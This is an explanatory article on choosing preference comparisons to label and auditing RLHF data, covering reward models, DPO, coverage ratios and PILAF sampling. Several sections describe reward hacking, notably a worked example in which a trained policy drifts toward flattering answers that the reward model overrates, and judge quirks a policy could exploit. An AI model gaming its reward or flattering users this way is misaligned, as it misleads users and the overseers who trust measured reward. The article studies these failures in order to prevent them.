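# Choosing comparisons to label and auditing preference data for gaps

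## How comparisons train a language model

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt someone judged better. Developers use them to train language models after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A pretrained model can produce a recipe, but pretraining does not favour helpful recipes over useless ones. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write the ideal answer to every prompt, so the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from such choices.

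A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one, and a preference dataset is a collection of comparisons. Labeling takes time and money, so nobody can label every pair of responses that a model might give. A dataset can also contain no examples of some kinds of response that the model will produce after training. Active selection addresses the first problem by choosing which candidate pairs (pairs without a label yet) to send to annotators, so that each label is as informative as possible. An adversarial audit addresses the second by deliberately searching for inputs on which the data, or a model trained on it, gives the wrong guidance.

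### From a label to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for most later work. About 40 contractors wrote answers that OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3, then ranked between four and nine model responses to a prompt. A ranking of four responses yields 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36. These comparisons overlap heavily, so the number of comparisons in a dataset is a poor guide to how much information it contains. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to feed in each prompt's comparisons as one unit.

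The comparisons train a reward model, which gives each response a score. To build one, developers take a language model, strip off the layer that predicts the next word and put in a layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The Bradley-Terry model then links scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

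The left side is the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the two responses have rewards of 3 and 2, the gap is 1 and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so annotators should prefer the first response about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels likely. With $y_w$ for the response that the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the other, the loss on one comparison is

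$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks the response with the higher score and 1.31 if the annotator picks the other. The push on the reward gap equals the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, so it is 0.27 for the expected label and 0.73, almost three times as large, for the surprising one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, the whole procedure is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

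Disagreement among annotators is not in itself a defect. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If 100 people labelled the pair above and 73 chose the first response, the loss would be lowest at a reward gap of almost exactly 1, because the 27 dissenting labels would keep the gap from growing larger. If all 100 chose the same response, the loss would keep falling however large the gap grew. When a pair has only one label, the reward model has to infer the size of the gap from similar pairs.

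### What comparisons leave open

Adding 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves every probability in the formula unchanged, because the 100 cancels in the subtraction. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy in RLHF. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. A score of 5 for an answer about tax law and 2 for a poem is no evidence that the tax answer is better. OpenAI had to set the zero point itself, by making the contractors' own written answers average 0.

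A label also doesn't show that the preferred response is good. If both candidates are bad, the annotator still picks one, and the reward model learns which fault people mind less.

Comparisons chain together. If A beats B and B beats C, the labels imply that A ranks above C, even though nobody compared them. A response unlike anything in the dataset has no such chain linking it to other responses. Its score depends on the features it shares with labelled responses, and many reward functions fit the labels equally well but give it different scores. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the inference "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data". Coverage is the degree to which a dataset contains the kinds of response that a given policy produces.

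### From a reward to a policy

The policy is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Reinforcement learning changes it so that high-scoring responses become more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

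KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model are identical, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty preserves variety and keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate.

How well it does that depends on $\beta$. The objective has an exact solution:

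$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, so that one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Suppose also that the reward model overrates some unusual kind of response by one point, and that the starting model gave one such response for every 10,000 ordinary ones. At the optimum, the unusual kind is about twice as common as the ordinary kind. Training may not reach the optimum, but it moves the model in that direction, and annotators who saw only samples from the starting model would almost never have seen the unusual kind. This is one way reward hacking can happen, in which a model gains measured reward through behaviour that people do not prefer.

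Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above to express the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Substituting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss for training the policy directly on the comparisons.

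### Three ways the data can fail

A dataset can mislead because its labels are wrong, it has too few of them, or it has none for the kind of response that matters, and each problem needs a different remedy.

Random labelling errors do less visible harm than one might expect. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets, and the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Flips at that rate turn a 73% preference into a 59% preference, so the preferred response still ranks first. The reward margin falls from 1 to about 0.37, but accuracy does not measure its size. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that accuracy also held up better than the margin on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Swapping 16% of the labels was enough to halve the average margin of one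 small model, and swapping 33% did so for a larger one. With half the labels swapped, no information about preference remains, and the scores followed the length of the response instead.

Labeling mistakes that all point the same way are worse than random ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) works through a case in which the annotators' condition moves a preference from 50% to 53%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this shifts the reward by only 0.12, but at $\beta = 0.1$ that more than triples a response's odds in the optimal policy. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would only confirm the shift. It is hard to say how common wrong labels are. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share in widely used datasets anywhere from slight to nearly 50%, but this estimate counts comparisons flagged by a detection procedure, and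 some of those could be close calls rather than mistakes.

Having too few labels is a different problem. The labels may all be correct but still leave the reward uncertain in a way that more labels would resolve, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Labeling pairs at random reduces this uncertainty slowly. Among the four datasets that Shen and colleagues tested, the one that benefited most from extra data gained 2.4% to 4.7% in accuracy each time its size doubled. Active selection aims to address this problem by using an acquisition rule, a formula or procedure for choosing which candidate pairs to label, to pick the most informative pairs.

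Adding more data of the same sort doesn't fill the gap left by a missing kind of response. Shen and colleagues found that reward models trained on 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, scored higher on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, than those trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) attribute many reward-model failures to limited coverage. They look for these failures with an adversarial audit, a method suited to finding missing kinds of response. They generate variants of a preferred response that should still count as good, then keep the variants that the reward model scores below the response annotators rejected.

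Selecting which comparisons to label only partly helps to fill gaps in the data, because an acquisition rule can pick only from responses that some model has already generated. Neither selection nor auditing repairs wrong labels. Selection may even lead to more of them, because people often disagree on the pairs for which a reward model's predictions are least certain. An audit can expose a consistent labelling error, but only if whoever checks the findings does not make the same error.

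### The loop

Put together, the two remedies make a cycle:

1. Generate several candidate responses to each prompt.
2. Estimate each response's reward, and how uncertain the estimate is.
3. Select the pair whose label looks most useful.
4. Label it.
5. Train the reward model on the comparisons collected so far and the policy on the reward model, or train the policy directly with DPO.
6. Audit the result by searching for responses that it scores wrongly.
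7. Add corrected comparisons to the dataset and start again.

Published systems tend to cover part of this. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) covers selection. In it, 30 open-weight models answer each prompt, a reward model with uncertainty estimates picks two of the answers, and each new batch of labels updates that reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang cover the audit. They start from a finished dataset, generate variants for 5% of its comparisons, add those the reward model got wrong, and retrain.

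Collecting comparisons repeatedly matters because training changes the policy's responses. OpenAI noted in 2022 that it could collect new comparisons with each improved model, though most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead use new responses from the current policy and make an update after every 64 prompts.

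### Judges in place of people

Most experiments on selection and auditing replace human annotators with a judge, which is a language model or reward model that labels the responses. Melikidze and colleagues have a large language model rate each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and they label the response with the higher average as preferred. They say they do this to compare selection methods under controlled conditions at lower cost, not to fully replace human judgement. Asghari and colleagues use a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. It scores both responses, and they then draw the label at random using the Bradley-Terry probability given by the two scores.

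The case for using a language model to label comparisons is decent. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulation framework for preference training, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, while one human agreed with the others 66% of the time. But GPT-4 was far more consistent than people, and that changed the outcome of training. With human labels, optimizing harder against the reward model improved responses up to a point and then made them worse. This decline never appeared with GPT-4's labels, so a researcher would have greatly overestimated how long they could keep optimizing. The decline returned when the experimenters used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. That noisier simulation ranked training methods almost exactly as human data did, with a correlation of 0.98.

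So a judge's labels are more reliable evidence of which of two methods is better than of how much better it is. An acquisition rule that needs a tenth of the labels when they come from that judge could well need a different fraction with human labels, which are less consistent. Asghari and colleagues restore some of the noise by drawing choices at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which human choices may not follow.

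The same simulator also scores their final policies. In such an experiment, the judge's score is the gold reward, the score treated as the truth, so a policy gets full credit even if it learns to raise that score in ways people would dislike. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites findings that judges do have quirks a policy could exploit, such as favouring longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own outputs. A safer design keeps human labels to check the judge against. For *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash relabelled 155,577 comparisons that already had human labels, so the two sets of labels cover the same prompts and responses.

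Audits are more exposed to the problem than selection is, because they target unusual responses, which judges assess least reliably. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* also cites evidence that the accuracy of harmfulness judges can fall close to chance on the kind of material produced by red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to provoke bad behaviour.

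## When a dataset covers what the policy does

A reward model learns from the responses in its dataset, but developers use it to score the responses that the policy gives. The coverage ratio compares the two. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ it is

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's probability of giving the response and $\mu$ is the response's probability in the data. A ratio of 100 means that the policy gives the response 100 times as often as it occurs in the data, so training leans on scores that few labels have shaped. If the data can never contain the response but the policy can give it, the ratio is infinite.

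Suppose every answer to some prompt is plain, detailed or flattering, and the reward model overrates all three, but flattery far more than the others:

| Answer | Share of the data | Reward error | Share of the policy's answers | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 0.1 | 20% | 0.29 |
| Detailed | 29.5% | 0.1 | 20% | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.5% | 2.0 | 60% | 120 |

The reward model's average error on the data is $0.70 \times 0.1 + 0.295 \times 0.1 + 0.005 \times 2.0$, or about 0.11. On the policy's answers, the same model's average error is $0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 2.0 = 1.24$. This is about 11 times as large because the policy mostly gives the kind of answer the reward model gets wrong.

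Training need not be extreme to produce the 20/20/60 policy. Suppose the starting model's answers have the same mix as the data, and the reward model scores flattery 1 point above a plain answer and 0.86 above a detailed one. With a KL weight $\beta$ of about 0.17, the 20/20/60 policy is then the optimum of the RLHF objective. Subtracting the reward model's errors shows that people rate flattery 0.9 points below a plain answer.

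### Why a held-out test misses the problem

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which come from the same dataset but aren't used in training. In the example, only about 1% of pairs drawn from the dataset contain one flattering answer and one of another kind. A reward model that gets all of those wrong and everything else right is 99% accurate. Among pairs drawn from the policy, 48% are of this kind, so its accuracy falls to 52%. A held-out set of 1,000 comparisons would contain about ten that reveal the fault, and developers could easily dismiss those errors as noise because annotators often disagree.

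Real reward models show a milder version of this. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs. They sampled some pairs on-policy, meaning from the current version of the policy, which here was a 2.8-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. They took the rest from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses, and used another reward model to label all the pairs.

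| Prompts with on-policy pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

Anyone choosing by UltraFeedback accuracy would pick the first model, which is the least accurate of the five on the responses it has to score. Razin and colleagues found that models with this profile trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. But replacing half of the pairs, as in the middle row, recovered most of the on-policy accuracy and barely lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback.

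High accuracy on the policy's own responses is not enough either. The same researchers built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave likely responses nearly equal scores. Training with it raised the gold reward more slowly than training with less accurate models, because policy updates depend on how far apart the scores are.

Benchmark scores can also miss problems that appear when a reward model is used to train a policy. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies under PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Policy performance dropped significantly when the reward model's training prompts differed from the prompts used for PPO, or when the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

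### What low error does guarantee

The subtitle of Fluri and colleagues' *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) puts the general point as "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. An inequality in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, by Tang, Chen and He (2026), gives the part of the guarantee that survives. Write $\hat r$ for the learned reward and $r^*$ for the true one. Then

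$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - r^*]\big| \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(\pi/\mu)^2\big]}$$

The left side is the average error on the policy's responses. The square root on the right is the typical error on the data, and $C$ is the factor by which the policy can magnify it. $C$ equals 1 if the policy and the data have the same distribution.

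In the flattery example, the typical error is 0.17 and $C$ is 8.5, so the bound is 1.47, not far above the actual value of 1.24. Nearly all of $C$ comes from the flattering answers.

The inequality requires the data to give some probability to every response the policy can produce, and $C$ to be finite. Tang and colleagues also scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, but this step of their argument works on any scale. A developer can't simply compute the bound, because the typical error depends on the true reward, which comparisons don't directly reveal.

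The dataset also needs to cover the prompts the policy will receive. Tang and colleagues show that $C$ is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in responses. If coding questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts and 25% of the prompts in use, the first factor is about 2.6, even if the policy has not changed.

### Global and partial coverage

How much coverage a training method needs depends on which policies it might produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compare two coverage conditions in *The Importance of Online Data*, assuming that the responses in the data come from the starting model, so $\mu = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

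Global coverage requires a single number $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ that the coverage ratio never exceeds for any policy or response. In the example, a policy that always flatters has a ratio of $1/0.005 = 200$, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is 200. For real text, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is far larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a model writes) and summaries 53 tokens long, there are about $10^{249}$ possible responses. At least one of them must have a probability of $10^{-249}$ or less, and a policy that always gave that response would have a ratio of at least $10^{249}$. Global coverage is therefore a useful condition only if something limits the policies that training can reach.

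Partial coverage requires a limit on the ratio only for policies within some KL divergence of the starting model. In the example, the ratio can't exceed about 12 for policies with a KL of at most 0.1, or about 61 for policies with a KL of at most 1.

Song and colleagues argue that DPO needs global coverage, while online reinforcement learning can work with partial coverage. "Online" here means that the policy generates new responses during training, not that anyone collects new labels.

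Their argument against DPO needs only three possible responses, one of which the starting model never gives. Suppose DPO's implied reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is 0.01 too low for the other two, which are the only responses in the data. With $\beta = 0.1$, each of their probabilities is then about 9.5% lower than it should be. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the missing 9.5% goes to the third response. This doesn't affect DPO's loss, because the third response appears in no comparison, but it makes the policy's KL divergence from the starting model infinite. The RLHF objective subtracts that divergence, so the policy's value is minus infinity despite a nearly perfect fit to the data.

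Online reinforcement learning computes its penalty on the policy's own responses, so the penalty would include the third response. Suppose also that the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. Moving away from the starting model can then gain at most $2R'$ in reward, and a policy that maximizes the objective never incurs a penalty larger than its gain. Its KL divergence from the starting model is therefore at most $2R'/\beta$, and the data need to cover only policies within that distance. For both methods, the loss of value compared with the best policy is at most proportional to a coverage limit times the typical reward error on the data. That limit is the global one for DPO and the partial one for reinforcement learning.

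The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that true rewards are bounded, and that both methods learn equally accurate rewards on the data. Because it compares worst cases, it shows that a good fit doesn't rule out a terrible DPO policy, but not that DPO training will produce one. Language models give every response at least a tiny probability, so the divergence isn't infinite in practice, though it can still be very large.

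The guarantee for reinforcement learning is also weaker than it sounds. With scores between $-1$ and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20. A policy that always flatters has a KL of 5.3, which is within the limit. Song and colleagues warn that a small KL doesn't ensure a small coverage ratio. For example, a response that the policy gives 1% of the time can have a ratio of $e^{100}$ and add only 1 to the KL.

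To test the mechanism, researchers added a KL penalty to DPO, computed on the policy's own responses, and called the result HyPO. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and the KL was 49 instead of 69. With a smaller model, HyPO's win rate was 46.4%, compared with 42.2% for DPO, and the KL was 27 instead of 45. Both methods used the same labels, so the gain came from limiting how far the policy moved from the reference model. HyPO's win rate was still lower than PPO's.

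Some methods need even less coverage. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) describes pessimistic algorithms, which lower a policy's estimated value where the data leave it uncertain. To compete with a given good policy, these algorithms need data that cover that policy, but not every policy near it. Song and colleagues conjecture that ordinary RLHF can't achieve this because a KL penalty is too weak a form of caution.

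### How far a dataset lets a policy move

These bounds don't predict when a real policy will start to get worse. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They trained small reward models on labels from a large one, whose score served as the gold reward, and tracked that reward as they optimized against the small ones. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

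$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The curve rises, peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$ and then falls. The whole gain has disappeared when $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak, which is about 7.4 times the KL. Larger reward models had a smoothly changing $b$, so the researchers could predict the height of the peak.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

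Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the number of comparisons changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

for $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. Their theory treats responses as independent draws from a bell curve of rewards. A policy that stays within $K$ of the starting model can gain at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The other limit comes from coverage. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and, in this model, carry no information about any others. The policy can't do better than to pick the best response that someone has labelled, and the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a bell curve grows only as $\sqrt{2\log n}$.

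The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For the smallest reward model without label noise, the formula explained about 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, while growth proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80%. In that case $\log M$ fit about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

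The test covered a narrower range than real training does. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies and mostly used best-of-$N$, which generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-$N$ can make a response at most $N$ times as likely, so even at their largest $N$ of 8,192 the coverage ratio stays below 8,192 and the KL is only about 8. The policies that Song and colleagues trained had KLs between 27 and 69. The theory also assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about their rewards. Active selection breaks that assumption, and Aouad and colleagues leave the question of whether it can beat the formula for later work.

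A KL budget that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), training without a penalty for diverging from the starting model caused severe over-optimization in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached similar KLs without collapsing immediately.

### Why coverage changes during training

A fixed dataset may cover the starting model well and the trained model badly, because each update changes the numerator of the coverage ratio but not the denominator. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited comparisons from the starting model don't necessarily solve this. Their argument applies when the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. Training then fits responses that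 are common in the data more closely, at the expense of rarer ones, and a different tradeoff would be better once the policy has changed.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, weighting each one by the product of its two responses' coverage ratios. In the flattery example, a pair of plain answers gets a weight of 0.08, a flattering answer against a plain one gets 34, and a pair of flattering answers gets 14,400. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons has roughly a one-in-four chance of containing a pair of flattering answers, so the retrained model could depend on a single label.

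Ackermann and colleagues keep the weights from becoming extreme by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns even a weight of $e^{100}$ into about 1.1. On a summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and their method raised this to 73.6%. The gold reward model that supplied the labels also judged the summaries, but a run with GPT-4.1 nano in both roles showed a similar gain, from 57.0% to 70.4%.

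Because the weights are so flat, it is unclear how much the reweighting contributed. The method also measures the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate comparison with one run per method, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from letting the policy move further in stages, and a smaller part from the corrected reward model.

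Reweighting also can't supply missing labels. If the data contained no flattering answers, somebody would have to collect some, either by sampling from the current policy or by searching for what the dataset lacks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work in which repeated retraining on updated human feedback slowed over-optimization, with smaller gains each round.

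An imperfect reward model can still help a developer decide where those labels should come from. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who has several reward models of unknown quality, perhaps built for another language or a related task. Each one implies a policy that could generate responses for people to compare. The paper proves that, with a KL penalty, the closer a policy's value is to the best possible, the better its responses cover those of the best policy. The developer can therefore choose the policy that wins most often, without knowing in advance which reward model is most accurate.

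The bound is numerically very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, a policy only 0.001 short of the best value could still have a coverage coefficient in the millions. The result also depends on the penalty. Without it, two policies can have almost the same value and never give the same response, so data from one would contain none of the other's responses.

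## Generating the responses to compare

The way a developer generates candidate responses limits what an acquisition rule can select, because the rule can't choose a response that was never generated. *AERO* (2026), a method for collecting comparisons while the policy trains, draws 20 responses to each prompt from the latest policy, which gives 190 possible pairs, and treats them as a stand-in for every response the policy could give. If the policy flatters in 0.5% of its answers, a set of 20 has a 9.5% chance of containing a flattering one. If it flatters once in 10,000 answers, the chance is 0.2%.

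### Where candidate responses come from

The simplest source is the starting model, because a developer can generate and label all its responses before training begins. These responses show which behaviours training could amplify, but they become less informative as the policy moves away from the starting model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this problem using a coverage coefficient $C$, which compares how much response features vary under the best policy with how much they vary in the data. In the worst case, any method that learns only from the starting model's responses needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to bring its parameters within $\varepsilon$ of their correct values.

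Sampling from the current policy can require far fewer comparisons than sampling from the starting model. After a first batch of roughly $C$ comparisons, the policy's own responses cover the best policy better, so each batch is more informative than the last. The total needed is about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ is the maximum distance between the best policy's parameters and the starting model's. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and ignoring constants, sampling from the starting model takes 10 million comparisons, while sampling from the current policy takes 250,000.

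The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a policy that weights a fixed list of features, which is much simpler than a language model. It also doesn't show that the first batch can be smaller, since that batch comes from the starting model either way. Kim and colleagues suggest labelling more responses early in training, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

A pool of different models, like the 30 in ActiveUltraFeedback, can supply responses that neither the starting model nor the current policy would produce. If a developer samples equally from 30 models, the coverage ratio is at most 30 times what the best-matching model would give alone, even if the other 29 match poorly. But a pool provides less information about the responses the policy itself tends to produce. Razin and colleagues trained a reward model entirely on other models' responses, and it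 was inaccurate at comparing pairs of the policy's own responses.

Developers can also mix sources. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a way to update part of an existing dataset. For a chosen share of the prompts, the starting model generates several new responses, and a reward model picks the best. If that response scores higher than the dataset's preferred response, it replaces the preferred response. Otherwise, it replaces the rejected one. The procedure samples at a temperature of 0.6, which makes unlikely words even rarer. If the model would choose between two words with probabilities of 99% and 1%, this setting cuts the 1% to about 0.05%. A routine temperature setting can therefore exclude responses that an acquisition rule should consider.

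In theory, a well-designed mixture doesn't depend on the starting model's coverage. Kim and colleagues take half the responses from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen so that no response's reward remains poorly determined. Two rounds of labelling are then enough. But finding that distribution means solving a separate problem over all possible responses for every prompt, which is infeasible for ordinary text.

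### PILAF: sampling from tilted versions of the policy

Two responses from the same policy are often too similar for a label to teach much. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues change how the policy generates them in *PILAF* (2025), short for Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback. They start from DPO's implied reward, $r_\theta = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and define two tilted versions of the current policy $\pi_\theta$:

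$$\pi^+ = \frac{\pi_\theta\, e^{r_\theta}}{Z^+}, \qquad \pi^- = \frac{\pi_\theta\, e^{-r_\theta}}{Z^-}$$

$Z^+$ and $Z^-$ are the totals that make the probabilities add up to 1. The first version favours responses that training has made more likely, and the second brings back those that training has made less likely. Take a prompt with three possible responses:

| Response | Implied reward | Policy | $\pi^+$ | $\pi^-$ |
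|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| C | −1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

The $\pi^+$ column is the policy's probabilities multiplied by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^{-1}$, which gives 0.50, 0.82 and 0.07, then divided by their sum, 1.39. The $\pi^-$ column is calculated the same way with the signs of the exponents reversed, and the sum is 1.15.

The theoretical method then proceeds as follows:

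1. With probability $Z^+Z^-/(1+Z^+Z^-)$, which is 62% here, draw one response from $\pi^+$ and the other from $\pi^-$.
2. Otherwise, draw both from the policy.
3. Get a label and update the policy with DPO, giving more weight to prompts where $Z^+Z^-$ is larger.

A tilted pair contains both B and C 28% of the time, compared with 12% for a pair from the policy. It contains the same response twice 24% of the time instead of 38%, so it wastes fewer labels.

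The reason for these particular tilts lies in the shape of the sigmoid, which flattens as the reward gap grows. DPO's update on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta r^*) - \sigma(\Delta r_\theta)$, where $\Delta r^*$ is the true gap and $\Delta r_\theta$ the implied one. The update that would improve the true objective fastest uses $\Delta r^* - \Delta r_\theta$ instead. When the two gaps are close, DPO's version is smaller by a factor of about $\sigma'(\Delta r_\theta)$, the slope of the sigmoid, so DPO reacts too weakly to pairs with wide gaps. PILAF compensates by drawing such pairs more often, in proportion to

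$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}$$

for an implied gap of $z$. This is 4 for a gap of 0 and 9.5 for the gap of 2 between B and C, so that pair gets 2.4 times the boost of a pair with equal rewards.

Feng and colleagues call the method optimal in two senses. First, DPO's update points in the direction that increases the true objective fastest, apart from a second-order error. Second, with many labels, the remaining uncertainty is smallest for the parameters that affect the objective most, so the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to the number of parameters divided by the number of comparisons.

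Both results assume Bradley-Terry preferences. The first is a good approximation only once the implied gaps are close to the true ones, which is least likely early in training. The second also assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward exactly, and it holds only in the limit of unlimited data. Neither result rules out another sampler that needs fewer labels.

The practical version approximates this by using an even split instead of the 62% and tilting one token at a time. At each step, it combines the scores $h$ that the two models assign to possible next tokens, and samples using $(1+\beta)h_\theta - \beta h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for $\pi^+$ or $(1-\beta)h_\theta + \beta h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for $\pi^-$. Generating a pair takes 1.5 times as much computation on average because tilted responses need both models, but the labeling cost doesn't change.

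To test PILAF, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from HH-RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$. The objective was the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and the final scores. They compared PILAF with ordinary on-policy sampling, a best-of-8 method that pairs the responses with the highest and lowest implied rewards, and a hybrid that pairs one response from the policy with one from the starting model and uses a modified loss.

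| Method | Reward, large batches | KL | Objective | Reward, continuous labelling | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

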